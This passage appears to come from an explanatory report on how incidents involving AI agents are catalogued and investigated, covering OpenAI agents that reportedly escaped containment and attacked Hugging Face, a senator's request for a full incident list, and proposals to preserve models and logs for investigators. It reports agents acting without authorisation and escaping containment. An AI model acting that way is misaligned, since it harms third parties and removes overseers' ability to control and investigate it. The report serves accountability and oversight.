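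These counts depend on how one classifies borderline cases. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server, so it might have identified the operator eventually, and its cell is unmarked. Parse's reconstruction shows that outsiders can recover some of an agent's activity without the operator's help, though not the instructions the agent had.

### Getting the missing cells

So far, operators have mostly chosen what to publish. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a US senator asked OpenAI to list, by 24 September, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The letter cites a Time magazine report that an OpenAI employee had said "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If that is right, the public catalogues are missing entire incidents, as well as details of the ones they list.

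Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) calls for a regulator that can make AI companies cooperate with an investigation. It cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who compared the limits on METR's inquiry to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash investigation. The comparison is fair for the scope of the inquiry, since METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose.

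Such a power would have to cover more than documents, because an investigator may need to replay a model's runs to grade what it knew. METR could not do this with OpenAI's research model. A duty to preserve the model, its software and its logs after a serious incident would allow investigators to fill in the entries on what the model knew once it is decided who should have access.
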